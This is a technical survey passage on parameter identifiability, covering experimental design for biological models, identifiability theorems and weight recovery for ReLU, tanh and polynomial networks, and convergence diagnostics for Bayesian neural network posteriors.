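The toxin doesn't help identify the parameters because every setting that fitted the earlier data predicts the same response to it. A sensitivity calculation would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues point out that the cell count is sensitive to the death rate early in the experiment, which wrongly suggests that an early dose of toxin would help.

The change in K must also be large enough relative to the noise in the counts. Lowering K by 50 lowers the population's ceiling by 33 if r = 0.45 and by 50 if no cells die. The difference of 17 is smaller than the noise in a single count, which has a standard deviation of 20. In the simulations, with a count every 15 minutes for 25 hours, lowering K by 50 left all three parameters unidentified. Lowering it by 200 for a suitable period identified all three, and lowering it by 400 narrowed the intervals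 further.

Changes to K that came too early, or lasted too briefly or too long, could also leave the parameters unidentified. With K lowered by 1,200, the search found two good periods for the change, one from hour 6.3 to hour 18.7 and one from hour 19.5 to hour 25. The count depends strongly on K only after about hour 13. Each period covers roughly half of the time after that and leaves the other half for comparison.

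All of this assumes the experimenter knows what the stimulus does. If cutting nutrients lowered K by a known percentage instead of a known amount, r/K would change by a known factor and the experimenter would learn nothing new. But a toxin that raised δ by a known percentage would now work. If the size of the effect is unknown, it becomes a fourth parameter to estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest first testing the stimulus on a system whose dynamics are known.

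The design also depends on the guessed parameter values, and Liu and colleagues recommend replacing the single guess with a distribution. It depends on the assumed noise as well. In *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, Qi and Baker (2025) chose measurement times for a similar growth model and found that the best times can change considerably when successive errors are correlated.

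Sometimes the modeller has narrowed the possibilities to two explanations and needs an experiment to choose between them. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the best experiment makes the two predictions differ as much as possible. They tested this approach on the Richards model, which adds an exponent γ that controls how abruptly growth stops. When they simulated data with γ = 8 and heavy noise, the best fit was about 3.7, and curves with γ fixed at 3 or even 1 looked just as good. Raising the growth rate hardly helped to separate γ = 8 from γ = 3. Raising the death rate once the populations had nearly stopped growing worked much better, as did repeatedly lowering and restoring the carrying capacity.

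### Reaching the internals

When a hidden quantity causes the ambiguity, the most direct remedy is to measure it. To test whether a proposed measurement would help, Maclaren and colleagues compute how it responds to the parameter changes that cannot be detected in the existing data. In the repressilator, the amount of the first protein responds to one of the three undetectable changes. Measuring it would separate that protein's two parameters but not the other two pairs, so the experimenter would need to measure all three proteins.

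If a substance can't be measured, adding a known amount of it can partly make up for the missing measurement. Liu and colleagues simulated a pathway in which protein A activates protein C both directly and through protein B, and only A and C can be measured. Three parameters describe how strongly A and B activate C and how fast C disappears. When nothing was added, the best fit put A's direct effect at zero, although the true value was 0.3. Adding A gave a good estimate of its direct effect but left B's effect undetermined. Adding C mainly improved the estimate of how fast C disappears.

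Adding B was the only option that gave all three parameters bounded ranges, but the acceptable values for C's disappearance formed two separate intervals, so its value was still uncertain. A researcher who cared only about A's direct effect would do better to add A.

### Reducing the model

The modeller can remove parameters until the rest are identified, instead of collecting more data. In the repressilator, fixing the undetectable combinations at any allowed value leaves three fewer parameters to estimate and doesn't change any RNA prediction. Most reductions are only approximate. Preston and colleagues describe a method called manifold boundary approximation. It moves the parameters in the direction that changes the output least until some become extremely large or small, and then replaces the model with its limiting form.

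On the saturation curve with two low readings, this path follows the valley of good fits as V and K grow together, and its limit is y = 0.98x. The readings determine this model's one parameter well, and the fit is excellent. But the model no longer contains K, so it can't be used to estimate K, and at x = 200 it predicts 196 instead of 67. Preston and colleagues advise checking both the fit and the predictions after any reduction, and here checking the fit alone would not reveal the problem.

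Reduction makes sense if nobody needs the lost parameters and the model will be used only under the conditions that justified removing them. It can make later work harder, though, because the reduced model can't incorporate new measurements of a component it leaves out.

### Predicting without identified parameters

The remaining option is to keep the full model, collect the parameter settings that fit the data, and trust only the predictions on which they agree. In *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) tested how well this works on a simulated signalling cascade. A stimulus activates protein K₁, which activates K₂, and so on to K₄, with feedback from K₄ to an earlier step. The model has nine parameters: four activation rates, four deactivation rates and the strength of the feedback. They switched the stimulus on for four hours and then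 off, recorded noisy hourly values, and sampled the posterior with MCMC.

With only the measurements of K₄, individual parameters still varied by about two orders of magnitude across the sampled settings. Yet these settings gave closely matching, correct predictions of how K₄ would respond to two very different patterns of stimulation. They also predicted its response after a tenfold increase or decrease in any one of the nine parameters, which is roughly what a drug or mutation might cause. They could not predict K₁, K₂ or K₃.

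The K₄ data had tightly constrained only one combination of parameters, the balance between the activation rates on one side and the deactivation rates and feedback on the other. The other eight directions in parameter space were poorly constrained, but evidently they had little effect on K₄. Measuring each additional protein constrained about one more combination and made that protein predictable too. With all four measured, the model predicted all four, although each parameter could still vary by about an order of magnitude.

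This result depended on the choice of stimulus. When the stimulus lasted one hour instead of four, the predictions for K₄ were vague even after the researchers had measured all four proteins. Measuring only one protein under the four-hour stimulus gave better predictions.

A wrong model was more dangerous, because its predictions could be precise but wrong. Grabowski and colleagues fitted a shortened cascade, in which K₁ acts directly on K₄, to data from the full one. It predicted the response to a new stimulus incorrectly, yet the predictions from its different fitted settings agreed about as closely as those from the correct model. Leaving out the feedback had the same effect. Such agreement shows only that the data constrain the prediction within that model, so it is not evidence that the model is right.

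If the structure is uncertain, the results favour including more possible mechanisms in the model. An 11-parameter version that allowed feedback to three different steps predicted as well as the true model. It did not determine the strength of any feedback but did suggest which one was dominant. All these tests used simulated data, and the successful models always contained the true mechanism as a special case, which nobody can guarantee for a real cell.

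The agreement also has to hold at the inputs where the modeller will use the model. The acceptable fits to the saturation curve nearly agree at x = 1.5 but differ widely at x = 200. A posterior sample can understate this disagreement. With flat priors and K capped at 1,000, 95% of the samples predict an output between roughly 90 and 170 at x = 200, a range that excludes the true value of 67. Before relying on a prediction, the modeller should therefore check the spread of the samples and also search directly for a parameter setting that fits the data but gives a different prediction.

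## When a network's function fixes its weights

The symbolic tests described earlier cannot handle ReLU units, so mathematicians have studied the structural identifiability of ReLU networks through geometry instead.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes [z]₊, which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output,

y = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + aₙ[wₙ·x + bₙ]₊ + c.

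Here wᵢ is the list of neuron i's incoming weights, bᵢ is its bias and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. A deeper network feeds the outputs of each hidden layer into the next.

### Reordering and rescaling

All ReLU networks share two symmetries. The first is reordering the neurons in a layer. The sum above doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and each produces its own copy of every peak in a posterior.

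The second is rescaling. For any positive λ, [λz]₊ = λ[z]₊. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore changes nothing. For example,

3[2x₁ − x₂ + 1]₊ = 1.5[4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2]₊.

A negative λ would not work, because [−z]₊ is positive exactly where [z]₊ is zero.

Researchers call a weight setting identifiable if every other setting with the same function differs from it only by reordering and rescaling.

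### How kinks reveal neurons

The function y = 2[x − 1]₊ is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. The position of the kink gives the ratio of the neuron's bias to its incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the outgoing weight multiplied by the absolute value of the incoming weight. The individual weights and bias remain undetermined, because multiplying the incoming weight and bias by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

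The kink alone doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, because [z]₊ = [−z]₊ + z. Turning a neuron round leaves behind a straight-line term, z, which some other part of the network would have to supply. Usually nothing can, but there are exceptions. A ramp that rises from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2 has two descriptions:

[x − 1]₊ − [x − 2]₊ = [1 − x]₊ − [2 − x]₊ + 1.

Flipping the signs of both neurons' input weights and biases leaves a difference of (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1, which the output bias can make up. This works only because the two slopes cancel exactly.

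With two inputs, the kinks of first-layer neurons are straight lines in the plane. Neurons in the second layer have kinks that bend. Suppose that the first layer computes h₁ = [x₁]₊ and h₂ = [x₂]₊, and that the output is

y = [h₁ + h₂ − 1]₊.

The second-layer neuron has its kink where h₁ + h₂ = 1. When x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the kink is the vertical line x₁ = 1. When both inputs are positive, the kink is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. It bends at x₂ = 0, where it meets the kink of the first-layer neuron h₂.

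The bend shows which neuron is in the earlier layer, because the later neuron's kink bends where it crosses the earlier one's. It also determines the product of two weights. Below the bend the output rises as x₁ − 1, and above it as x₁ + x₂ − 1. The extra x₂ comes from h₂, so h₂'s incoming weight times the second-layer neuron's weight on h₂ must be 1.

Rolnick and Kording (2020) built a reconstruction method on this idea in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) restate the exact guarantee in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. It applies when, in some region of the input space, every kink is visible in the output and the kinks of any two neurons in neighbouring layers cross. The function then determines all the hidden layers up to reordering and rescaling, except for the direction of each neuron in the last hidden layer, which stays ambiguous,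 as in the ramp. This holds only among settings that meet these conditions, so a very different setting that violates them could still compute the same function.

### An identifiable region in most architectures

Grillo and Montúfar close this gap. They prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has a non-empty open set of identifiable weight settings. Because the set is open, any setting close enough to one in the set is also identifiable. They compare each of these settings with every other setting of the same architecture, with no extra conditions.

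Earlier theorems placed tighter restrictions on the network's shape. Phuong and Lampert (2020) required layer widths that never increase, and Grigsby and colleagues (2023) required hidden layers at least as wide as the input. The new theorem covers networks that meet neither requirement, such as one with five inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons.

The proof has four steps:

1. Construct one suitable setting for each architecture. In a chosen region, the kinks of each layer form nearly parallel strips, and the next layer's kinks cut across all of them. At least one neuron in every layer is active at each input in the region, because a layer that is completely off would erase the kinks of the layers before it.
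2. Check that the crossings survive any sufficiently small change in the weights, which turns the single setting into an open set.
3. Show that the visible kinks and their crossings are properties of the function. Any other non-degenerate setting with the same function must therefore meet Rolnick and Kording's conditions too. Non-degeneracy also rules out the exact cancellations that let neurons turn round.
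4. Deal with degenerate settings, such as those with accidental alignments. They produce a lower-dimensional family of functions, so removing the settings that share a function with them still leaves an open set.

The theorem also determines the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. It equals the highest rank the sensitivity matrix from the Fisher calculation can reach over all weight settings and all finite sets of inputs.

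For every architecture that the theorem covers, the functional dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 parameters in its hidden layer and 3 + 1 = 4 in its output layer, so it has 13 parameters and a functional dimension of 10. Each hidden neuron removes one dimension because its incoming weights and bias can be scaled up, and its outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor, without changing the network's function. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't reduce the dimension, because it jumps between separate parameter settings instead of changing them gradually.

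In large networks, the functional dimension is only slightly smaller than the number of parameters. For example, a ReLU network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons each and 10 outputs has 25,720 parameters and a functional dimension of 25,630.

In the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper, "most ReLU networks" means most architectures, not most weight settings. The theorem guarantees that each architecture it covers has some region of identifiable settings, but it gives no lower limit on the size of that region, and Grillo and Montúfar list its volume as an open question. The functional dimension is a maximum, so the rank can be lower at a particular setting. They conjecture that some architectures with a layer of width one before the output have no identifiable settings.

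### Redundancy without a removable neuron

The exceptions include networks in which every neuron is needed to compute the function. Grillo and Montúfar prove that if a network has at least two hidden layers, every layer (including the output) has width at least two, and the last hidden layer has width at least four, then there is an open set of parameter settings in which removing any neuron would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it.

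Their construction uses two neurons in the last hidden layer that never switch off. Let p and q be the outputs of the layer before, which are never negative, and suppose that the two neurons compute

h₁ = 2p + q + 1 and h₂ = p + 2q + 1.

Both are always positive, so the ReLU has no effect on them and they create no kinks. Suppose h₁ feeds the first output and h₂ the second. We can replace h₁ with k = h₁ + h₂ = 3p + 3q + 2, which is also always positive, and feed k − h₂ to the first output. The outputs stay the same, but k is neither a rescaled copy of h₁ nor a relabelled one. Many other mixtures of h₁ and h₂ would also work.

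Deleting either neuron of the pair would change the network's function, because the two outputs need different combinations of p and q, and one always-active neuron can only add multiples of a single combination to both. The layer's other neurons can be ordinary ones with visible kinks.

Grillo and Montúfar count two free directions from this mixing after setting rescaling aside. They leave out a simpler adjustment, in which the bias of an always-active neuron rises and the output biases fall to compensate. This adds one more free direction for each of the two neurons.

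A network's function does not always determine which layer a kink comes from. Grillo and Montúfar describe a function of two inputs whose only kinks are three rays from a single point. They give three networks with two hidden layers that compute it, and in each network a different ray comes from the first layer. This happens only at degenerate parameter settings. At other settings, the bends determine the layer order. Every architecture their theorem covers also has an open set of parameter settings whose functions no shallower non-degenerate network of any width can compute.

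### How a later layer hides a kink

In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) work out exactly which settings are identifiable in a smaller class of networks. These networks have two hidden layers, with the output counted as the third layer, and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input.

One new symmetry arises when the second layer is always off at the point where a first-layer neuron switches on. Take h₁ = [x₁]₊ and h₂ = [x₂]₊ again, but let the output be

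y = [h₁ − h₂ − 1]₊.

The output is zero unless h₁ exceeds 1, so the first neuron's kink at x₁ = 0 does not appear in the output and can be moved. If h₁ becomes [x₁ + t]₊ and the second-layer bias becomes −1 − t, the two changes cancel wherever the output is positive. This works for every t ≥ −1, so the kink could lie on the line x₁ = 1 or anywhere to its left.

When the second hidden layer has only one neuron, as here, the hidden kink can change direction too. The pair h₁ = [x₁ − x₂]₊ and h₂ = [−x₂]₊, with the same second-layer neuron, gives the same output everywhere, even though the first neuron now switches on along a diagonal. With two or more neurons in the second layer, a hidden kink can still slide but cannot change direction.

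Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a non-degenerate setting in this class fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of three sign patterns occurs in the second layer:

- some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on and its outgoing weights are arbitrary;
- some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off and its bias can trade against the output biases;
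- every neuron has a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, and all its other weights and its bias are negative, which hides that first-layer neuron's kink.

The test depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, counting the sign patterns gives the share of settings that are identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on this share. The figures below come from an exact count based on their theorem.

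| Neurons in hidden layers 1 and 2 | A second-layer neuron is always off or always on | A first-layer kink is hidden | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 43.8% | 3.1% | 53.1% |
| 3 and 3 | 33.0% | 0.07% | 66.9% |
| 4 and 4 | 22.8% | 0.0004% | 77.2% |
| 8 and 8 | 3.1% | practically none | 96.9% |
| 4 and 100 | 99.8% | practically none | 0.2% |

Hidden kinks are rare even in small networks, and neurons that never change state cause most of the failures. The last row shows how strongly the network's shape affects the failure rate. With only four inputs, a second-layer neuron has a 1 in 16 chance of being always on or always off, so among 100 such neurons at least one almost certainly will be. The percentages are for random signs, and training could make any of the patterns more or less common.

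For networks in this class, Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two non-degenerate settings compute the same function. They expect networks with wider first layers to be much harder to analyse. They also construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the three together are not, so checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time can give the wrong answer.

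### Tanh, polynomial and attention layers

Theorems about other activation functions are older and in some ways stronger. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling a neuron does change the function, because tanh is curved. A layer of three tanh neurons therefore has 48 equivalent settings, from 3! = 6 orderings and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, rather than a continuous family.

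Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, showed that if a tanh network with one hidden layer has no redundant neurons, its function determines its weights except for reordering and sign changes of the hidden neurons. Deep ReLU networks lack this property.

Fefferman (1994) extended the result to deep tanh networks in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. Under mild conditions that exclude special weight settings, the function determines the number of layers, their widths and, up to the same symmetries, the weights. His proof uses complex-valued inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points, and the arrangement of these points reveals the neurons. The points play a similar role to the kinks in a ReLU network, but they cannot be observed by running the network on real inputs.

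In polynomial networks, each neuron raises its input to a fixed power r. Since (λz)ʳ = λʳzʳ, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any nonzero λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λʳ leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer also leaves it unchanged. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) ask when these are the only symmetries.

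If the power is too low, they are not. With r = 2 and one output,

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

so two quite different pairs of neurons compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer and no biases is identifiable for almost all weights if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1),

where d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, and d₀ and d₁ are at least 2. With three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, squaring is enough. With a single output, the condition asks for cubes.

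"Almost all" means the exceptions have zero volume. This is much stronger than the ReLU result, where identifiable and unidentifiable settings can both fill open regions of the same weight space.

Usevich and colleagues also prove that a deep polynomial network without biases is identifiable if each block of two successive layers is identifiable. If an earlier layer is narrower than a block's input, the block must be identifiable with a correspondingly smaller number of inputs. For the deep network, "identifiable" has the weaker meaning that at most finitely many inequivalent parameter settings produce the same function. The theorem justifies checking these networks block by block, a method that can fail for ReLU networks. It covers networks whose layers never widen, under mild conditions, and some that narrow and then widen again.

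Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have further symmetries. An attention head compares two positions in a text by multiplying one position's vector by a query matrix Q and the other's by a key matrix K, then taking the inner product of the results. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK leaves every inner product unchanged. In this design, a head with 64-dimensional queries has 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which its weights can change without changing the inner products, from this symmetry alone. Some models transform the queries and keys further before comparing them, which can restrict the choice of M.

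Listing such symmetries is easier than proving that there are no others. Grillo and Montúfar say that the classification of transformer symmetries has only recently started, and Usevich and colleagues cite identifiability results for particular types of polynomial attention layer. Neither that classification work nor those results prove that a standard language model's function fixes its weights.

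### Recovering weights by training imitators

Identifiability theorems show that an answer is unique, but they may not give a practical way to find it. An obvious approach is to train a second network (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher), and then read off the student's weights.

Training a student network to match a teacher often fails if the two are the same size. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) trained 20 same-sized students on the outputs of a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons. None matched the teacher. Gradient descent got stuck in local minima, where no small weight change improves the fit.

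Wider students fit much more reliably, but they have surplus neurons. Several student neurons may copy one teacher neuron and divide its outgoing weight among them. Others may share incoming weights unrelated to the teacher's and have outgoing weights that sum to zero. With ReLU and several similar activations, groups of neurons can also combine into a linear function.

Martinelli and colleagues observed that copies of teacher neurons should appear in every successful student, whereas the incoming weights of redundant neurons should vary from one student to the next. Their method uses this difference:

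1. Train students of increasing width until the error comes close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width, from different random starting weights, on the teacher's numerical outputs.
3. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and group those with similar incoming weights. Discard groups that are too small or poorly aligned, and keep one neuron from each remaining group.
4. For activations such as ReLU, where the sign of a neuron's weights is ambiguous, fit a linear correction to make up for neurons that point the wrong way.
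5. Use the recovered layer's outputs as inputs to new, shallower students, and repeat for the next layer.
6. Fine-tune the whole reconstructed network.

When the teacher had four hidden neurons, this method recovered the correct size from students two, four or eight times as wide, with an error at the limit of machine precision.

The larger test used 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. Martinelli and colleagues designed them to be difficult, with many parallel kinks, and gave them an activation function without sign or scaling symmetries. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of the 150, or 79%. Of the 118 reconstructions, 111 had exactly the right number of neurons and the other seven had up to four extra. Most of the teachers it failed to recover had many neurons relative to their number of inputs.

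They then tried teachers they had trained to classify images. The table shows their measure of error, the average cosine distance between true and recovered incoming weights, converted to an angle.

| Images | Activation | True neurons | Surplus neurons after recovery | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | tanh | 128 | 4% | 0.9° |
| MNIST (digits) | ReLU | 64 | 12% | 1.7° |
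| FashionMNIST (clothing) | softplus | 64 | 28% | 3.1° |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | sigmoid | 64 | 6% | 4.2° |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | softplus | 64 | 6% | 9.6° |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | ReLU | 64 | 92% | 4.0° |

The abstract reports less than 10% overhead in layer size, but 5 of the 15 networks in the full results exceed that. The reconstructed ReLU network for CIFAR10 had almost twice the true number of neurons. Its outputs still differed from the teacher's by only about 0.002 typically, so a close match in behaviour did not guarantee that the method had found the right network.

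The students did not need the teacher's own training images. Using queries with pictures of clothing, they recovered a digit classifier with 11% surplus neurons and an angle of about 1.2°. The method also reconstructed a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, adding only four surplus neurons, all in the last hidden layer. Pruning methods, which shrink a wide student by deleting weights or neurons, could not reach both the right size and a low error.

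All these networks are small, and Martinelli and colleagues say that the computation needed to reach a low enough error is the main obstacle to recovering larger ones. Their method also needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its top answer. In *Stealing part of a production language model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final projection layer of deployed language models, up to an unknown invertible linear transformation of the hidden coordinates.

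### Which teachers are hard to recover

Many studies of students and teachers draw the teacher's weights at random from a normal distribution. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, show that this choice hides large differences in difficulty. They compared three kinds of teacher with one hidden layer:

- in the "maximally dissimilar" kind, the neurons' incoming weights point in directions as different as possible, and half of the outgoing weights are +1 and half −1;
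- in the "standard" kind, the incoming weights are random, the biases are zero and the outgoing weights are randomly +1 or −1;
- in the "minimally dissimilar" kind, all the incoming weights point into one narrow cone, all the outgoing weights are +1, and the biases are evenly spaced.

They trained many students on each teacher and counted a student as successful only when its error fell below 10⁻¹⁸. In almost all settings, students matched the maximally dissimilar teachers most often and the minimally dissimilar ones least often. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when it had more inputs. The pattern was similar for ReLU, tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

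Student networks failed in two ways. Sometimes a neuron's kink moved beyond the edge of the data, so the neuron was either on for every available input or off for all of them. In other cases, all the kinks stayed within the data but settled in the wrong places. For example, two student neurons might copy the same teacher neuron and leave another unmatched.

The analysis of very small networks shows why idealised theory can miss the first kind of failure. With a single teacher neuron, unlimited Gaussian data and an output weight kept at its optimal value, a student neuron eventually reaches the correct position from any starting point. If it starts pointing the wrong way, however, its kink moves far outwards before returning. With finite data, the kink can move past the outermost data point and never return. In experiments with finite data and ordinary training, success depended strongly on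 the starting angle, and training always failed if the student's output weight began with the wrong sign.

The ranking of teachers by difficulty reverses in the idealised two-neuron case, which assumes unlimited data. That problem has bad local minima when the two teacher neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign, as they can in the easiest kind of teacher, but not when the signs match, as they do in the hardest kind. In practice, the hardest teachers are hard largely because more student neurons drift beyond the data, a problem that unlimited data removes.

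Sandbrink and colleagues found that raising the learning rate of the output weights, or lowering that of the hidden biases, substantially improved the success rate for all three kinds of teacher. A student's failure to recover the teacher's weights is therefore weak evidence about identifiability, because a training method may be unable to find those weights even when they are the only ones that produce the teacher's function.

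### From the whole function to a set of queries

The uniqueness theorems assume exact knowledge of the output at every input. Real queries are finite, and an imitation is never perfect. Consider two small ReLU networks:

y = [x]₊ + [x − 0.1]₊ and y = 2[x − 0.05]₊.

The first network has two neurons and the second has one. They agree for every x up to 0 and for every x from 0.1 upwards, so an investigator who queries them at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will get identical answers. A query at 0.05 would distinguish them, because the outputs there are 0.05 and 0, but an imitation error of that size would hide the difference. This is practical non-identifiability again, and it affects networks with similar neurons most.

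Limiting the range of inputs can also create redundancies that are absent when inputs are unrestricted. If every input is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1, a first-layer neuron with positive weights and a positive bias never switches off. An investigator can then change its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate, without changing the network's output on any real image. With unrestricted inputs, the same neuron would have a visible kink.

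The theorems for ReLU networks also compare only parameter settings of one known architecture. If the investigator allows extra neurons, the weights are no longer unique, because a neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 can be replaced by two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias, and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. Expand-and-Cluster avoids this by looking for the smallest network that computes the teacher's function. If the teacher contains duplicate neurons, the smallest network is not the teacher, and how the teacher splits the outgoing weight between the duplicates cannot be determined from behavioural data.

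Martinelli and colleagues set aside the additional symmetries of deep ReLU networks because they mostly involve structures that do not contribute to the output. Grillo and Montúfar's later construction is a counterexample, with two always-active neurons that both contribute to the output and cannot be removed. Different student networks would probably learn different mixtures of the two. Clustering would then yield no consistent pair to keep, and the linear correction would have to reproduce their combined effect. The reconstruction could match the teacher at every input without containing either neuron.

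## Applying Fisher tests and posterior sampling to neural networks

A neural network's architecture makes its weights non-identifiable, because many weight settings compute the same function and no amount of data can distinguish between them. Fisher tests and MCMC still run on networks, but their output is easy to misread when the question is about individual weights.

### One neuron

A single ReLU neuron without a bias computes

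y = a·max(0, wx).

Suppose that w is positive. The output is then awx for positive x and zero for negative x, so perfect data determine only the product aw. At a positive input, the derivative of y is wx with respect to a and ax with respect to w. These are in the ratio w : a at every positive input, and both are zero at every negative one. If S is the sum of the squared positive inputs, the Fisher matrix is

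F = (S/σ²) · [[w², aw], [aw, a²]].

The Fisher information matrix has eigenvalues (S/σ²)(a² + w²) and 0, so its rank is 1. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (a, −w), along which a rises and w falls by the same proportion. The rank is also 1 at every nearby setting of the weights, so the linearised test correctly classifies both weights as unidentifiable.

If precise data show that aw = 6, the posterior is a narrow ridge along the curve a = 6/w. If both weights have Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior density falls as a² + w² rises, so the posterior peaks where this sum is smallest on the curve, at a = w = √6 ≈ 2.45. The setting a = 1, w = 6 fits the data just as well, but its posterior density is about 270,000 times lower. The prior alone determines where the peak lies along the ridge, and doubling the prior standard deviation of a moves it to a ≈ 3.46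 and w ≈ 1.73.

Training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, produces the same preference for balanced weights. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) analyse this preference in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They note that a prior invariant under the rescaling symmetry would have to be proportional to 1/(aw), which is improper. Any proper prior therefore favours some part of the ridge.

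### Ten neurons, 3,628,800 modes

A layer of ten interchangeable neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, so each solution has that many equivalent copies. With tanh neurons, sign reversals multiply this by 2¹⁰, to about 3.7 billion.

These copies make the usual posterior summaries useless. In a tanh network with priors centred on zero, every setting and its sign-reversed partner are equally probable, so the posterior mean of every weight into or out of a hidden unit is zero. A network built from those means would return the same output for every input, even if the data had determined the function almost perfectly.

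Comparing each weight's posterior with its prior can mislead too. Kobialka and colleagues consider a linear network with M hidden neurons,

y = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_M w_M)x,

in which the data determine only the sum in brackets. Suppose that this sum is 6, that M = 100 and that every weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, each product vᵢwᵢ averages 0.06. The correlation between vᵢ and wᵢ is therefore only about 0.06, and each weight's posterior is nearly the same as its prior. Someone who looked at the weights one or two at a time would conclude that the data had taught them almost nothing, although they know the sum exactly.

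The Fisher matrix helps explain why. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the usual approximation to the posterior has precision matrix F + I/τ², where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where F is zero, the approximate posterior variance is the prior variance, τ². This approximation is rough. At the peak for the single ReLU neuron, the full curvature gives a variance of τ²/2 along the ridge rather than τ², because the prior pulls aw slightly below its best-fitting value and the resulting residual adds as much curvature in that direction as the prior does.

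Kobialka and colleagues tested these ideas with far more sampling than earlier studies, including 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for one network with four hidden layers. Weights in the middle layers had posteriors close to their priors, while weights in the first and last layers often did not. The samples also showed intricate correlations between weights, so the data had shaped the posterior even where individual weights stayed close to their priors.

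### Checking convergence on the function

Chains can disagree about a and w but agree about aw, just as they can disagree about V and K but agree about V/K. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) defines R̂ for an arbitrary function of the parameters, so an analyst can apply it to the network's outputs:

1. Choose a set of inputs, preferably including some unlike the training data.
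2. Compute the network's output at each input for every sample in every chain.
3. Calculate R̂ separately for each input.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 specialised processors to sample the posteriors of an image classifier and a film-review classifier. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on images and 98% on reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space. The limit of 1.1 is much looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, and fewer outputs would pass the stricter limit.

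*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in a regression problem, where the outputs converged reasonably well and the weights less well. Adjusting the sampler generally improved the results for the weights but did not appreciably change the predictions.

A check that requires less computation uses a few numbers that do not depend on the order of the neurons. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) computes R̂ for the log-likelihood, the log-prior and their sum. This is weaker than checking outputs, because two chains can fit the data equally well and still give different predictions for new inputs.

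Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call weight diagnostics uninformative for non-identifiable networks, but they also warn that diagnostics in function space, which compare the networks' outputs, can make chains look misleadingly alike. For example, if the same training procedure produced every chain's starting network, the chains may agree because none has left the family of functions where it began. Chains that agree at the chosen inputs may also differ at others.

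### Getting a sampler to work

ReLU networks are also hard to sample because a neuron can be off at every training input. Small changes to that neuron's weights then have no effect on the fit, so the likelihood can't guide a sampler in adjusting them. In the experiments in *Connecting the Dots*, samplers for ReLU networks often got stuck almost immediately, and many chains predicted worse than a linear model. Tanh networks did much better, but they too became less reliable as they grew.

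Kobialka and colleagues give a reason why extra width can help. For one positive input and incoming weights distributed symmetrically around zero, the probability that all M hidden neurons are off is 2⁻ᴹ, which is 25% for two neurons and about 0.1% for ten. As another remedy, *Connecting the Dots* proposes starting each chain from a trained network instead of a random setting, and several later methods do the same.

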